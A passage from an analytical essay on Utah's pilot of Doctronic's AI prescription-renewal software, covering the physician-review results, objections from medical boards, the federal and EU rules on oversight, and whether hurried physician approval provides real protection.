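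When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the cases that the software recommended for renewal, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a second opinion could only raise it. When the first doctor agreed with the software, no second doctor reviewed the case, though one might have objected to some of those renewals.

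The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She tells the software, truthfully, that she feels well and had her blood test last week. She has not heard that the test found a dangerously high potassium level, which lisinopril can make worse. Prescription records would not show the result. The software renews the drug. The reviewing doctor sees the same answers and agrees, so the case would count as a success in the table.

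Access to her medical record would probably have prevented the mistake. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make such access a condition of the pilot, and compared the software's information with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. The improvements listed in the state's slides include better requirements on health records, the removal of one drug, and the start of an independent evaluation.

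About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, so doctors had reviewed every renewal before it went out. The pilot was famous for letting software renew prescriptions without requiring anyone's approval, but this had not yet been tried. The results up to then are modest evidence that the software can prepare a renewal for a doctor to approve, but no direct evidence of what happens when approval isn't required.

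### What the medical bodies objected to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after the software was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that at every renewal a clinician must consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state's licensing division and policy office replied the next day that a physician was checking every renewal in the first phase (DOPL and OAIP, 2026).

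The American College of Physicians acknowledged this safeguard but objected to the later phases, in which software would approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It pointed out that a renewal request is sometimes a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions."

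These objections compare the software with a careful renewal, but doctors often renew prescriptions with less care. Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that prescribers handle emailed requests as unpaid work on top of a heavy administrative load, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thought the pilot deserved thoughtful analysis. A doctor who approves a renewal between two appointments may ask fewer questions than Doctronic's software does. The results published so far do not show which is safer, because they include no comparison with ordinary renewals. Such a comparison should cover how often patients run out of a drug while they wait.

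Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune the software to approve more requests and hoped to add drugs to the list. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI's pilot also renews existing prescriptions, with review before release at first and after release in later phases. Nolla Health's pilot covers prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, so software would help start a treatment rather than continue one that a clinician had chosen.

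Doctronic's own agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in late October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 months.

### Two laws, one program

The federal exemption requires that a professional be able to review the advice. Utah's agreement eventually allows listed drugs, at existing doses, to reach the patient without that review. In the first phase, Doctronic's software works partly like an adviser, since a doctor sees its recommendation and decides. From the second phase, it sends its decision straight to the pharmacy, which is very hard to describe as a recommendation to a professional who reviews its basis.

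Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement leaves it in force, so for now the pilot also depends on the FDA's restraint. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a former FDA chief counsel who thought the agency might defer to the states, as it had on medical marijuana, or might eventually act.

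The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

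### A right to review and no time to use it

Lawyers were discussing advice programs well before language models. Randolph Miller of the INTERNIST-1 project, Kenneth Schaffner and Alan Meisel examined them in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs in Clinical Medicine* (1985). The programs then advised a doctor, who was expected to judge the advice and take responsibility for acting on it. It was less clear whether a court would treat the advice as a service, which would require an injured patient to prove negligence, or as a product, whose maker can be liable for a defect even without negligence.

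Holding the doctor responsible makes sense if she had a real chance to judge the advice. A doctor with 120 renewals to approve at the end of the day would need six hours to spend three minutes on each. If she has one hour, she has 30 seconds for each, enough to read the drug's name and the software's summary but not to open the patient's record. She still has formal authority over all 120 prescriptions, but the software in practice decides most of them.

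The FDA's conditions do not cover this case. Unlike adjusting a ventilator, renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets is not time-critical, and the software may display its reasons adequately. The doctor is short of time because of her workload, which the software's maker does not set. Her approval then serves more to settle whom the patient can sue than to protect the patient.

Utah could measure how much protection the doctors' review provides during the pilot's first phase. The evaluators could add invented requests that contain a known danger, such as a recent test result that rules out the drug, and record how many the reviewing doctors catch and how long they spend on each. If the doctors miss most of them, ending the review would remove little protection, but the doctors' 91% agreement with the software would also be poor evidence that its renewals are safe.
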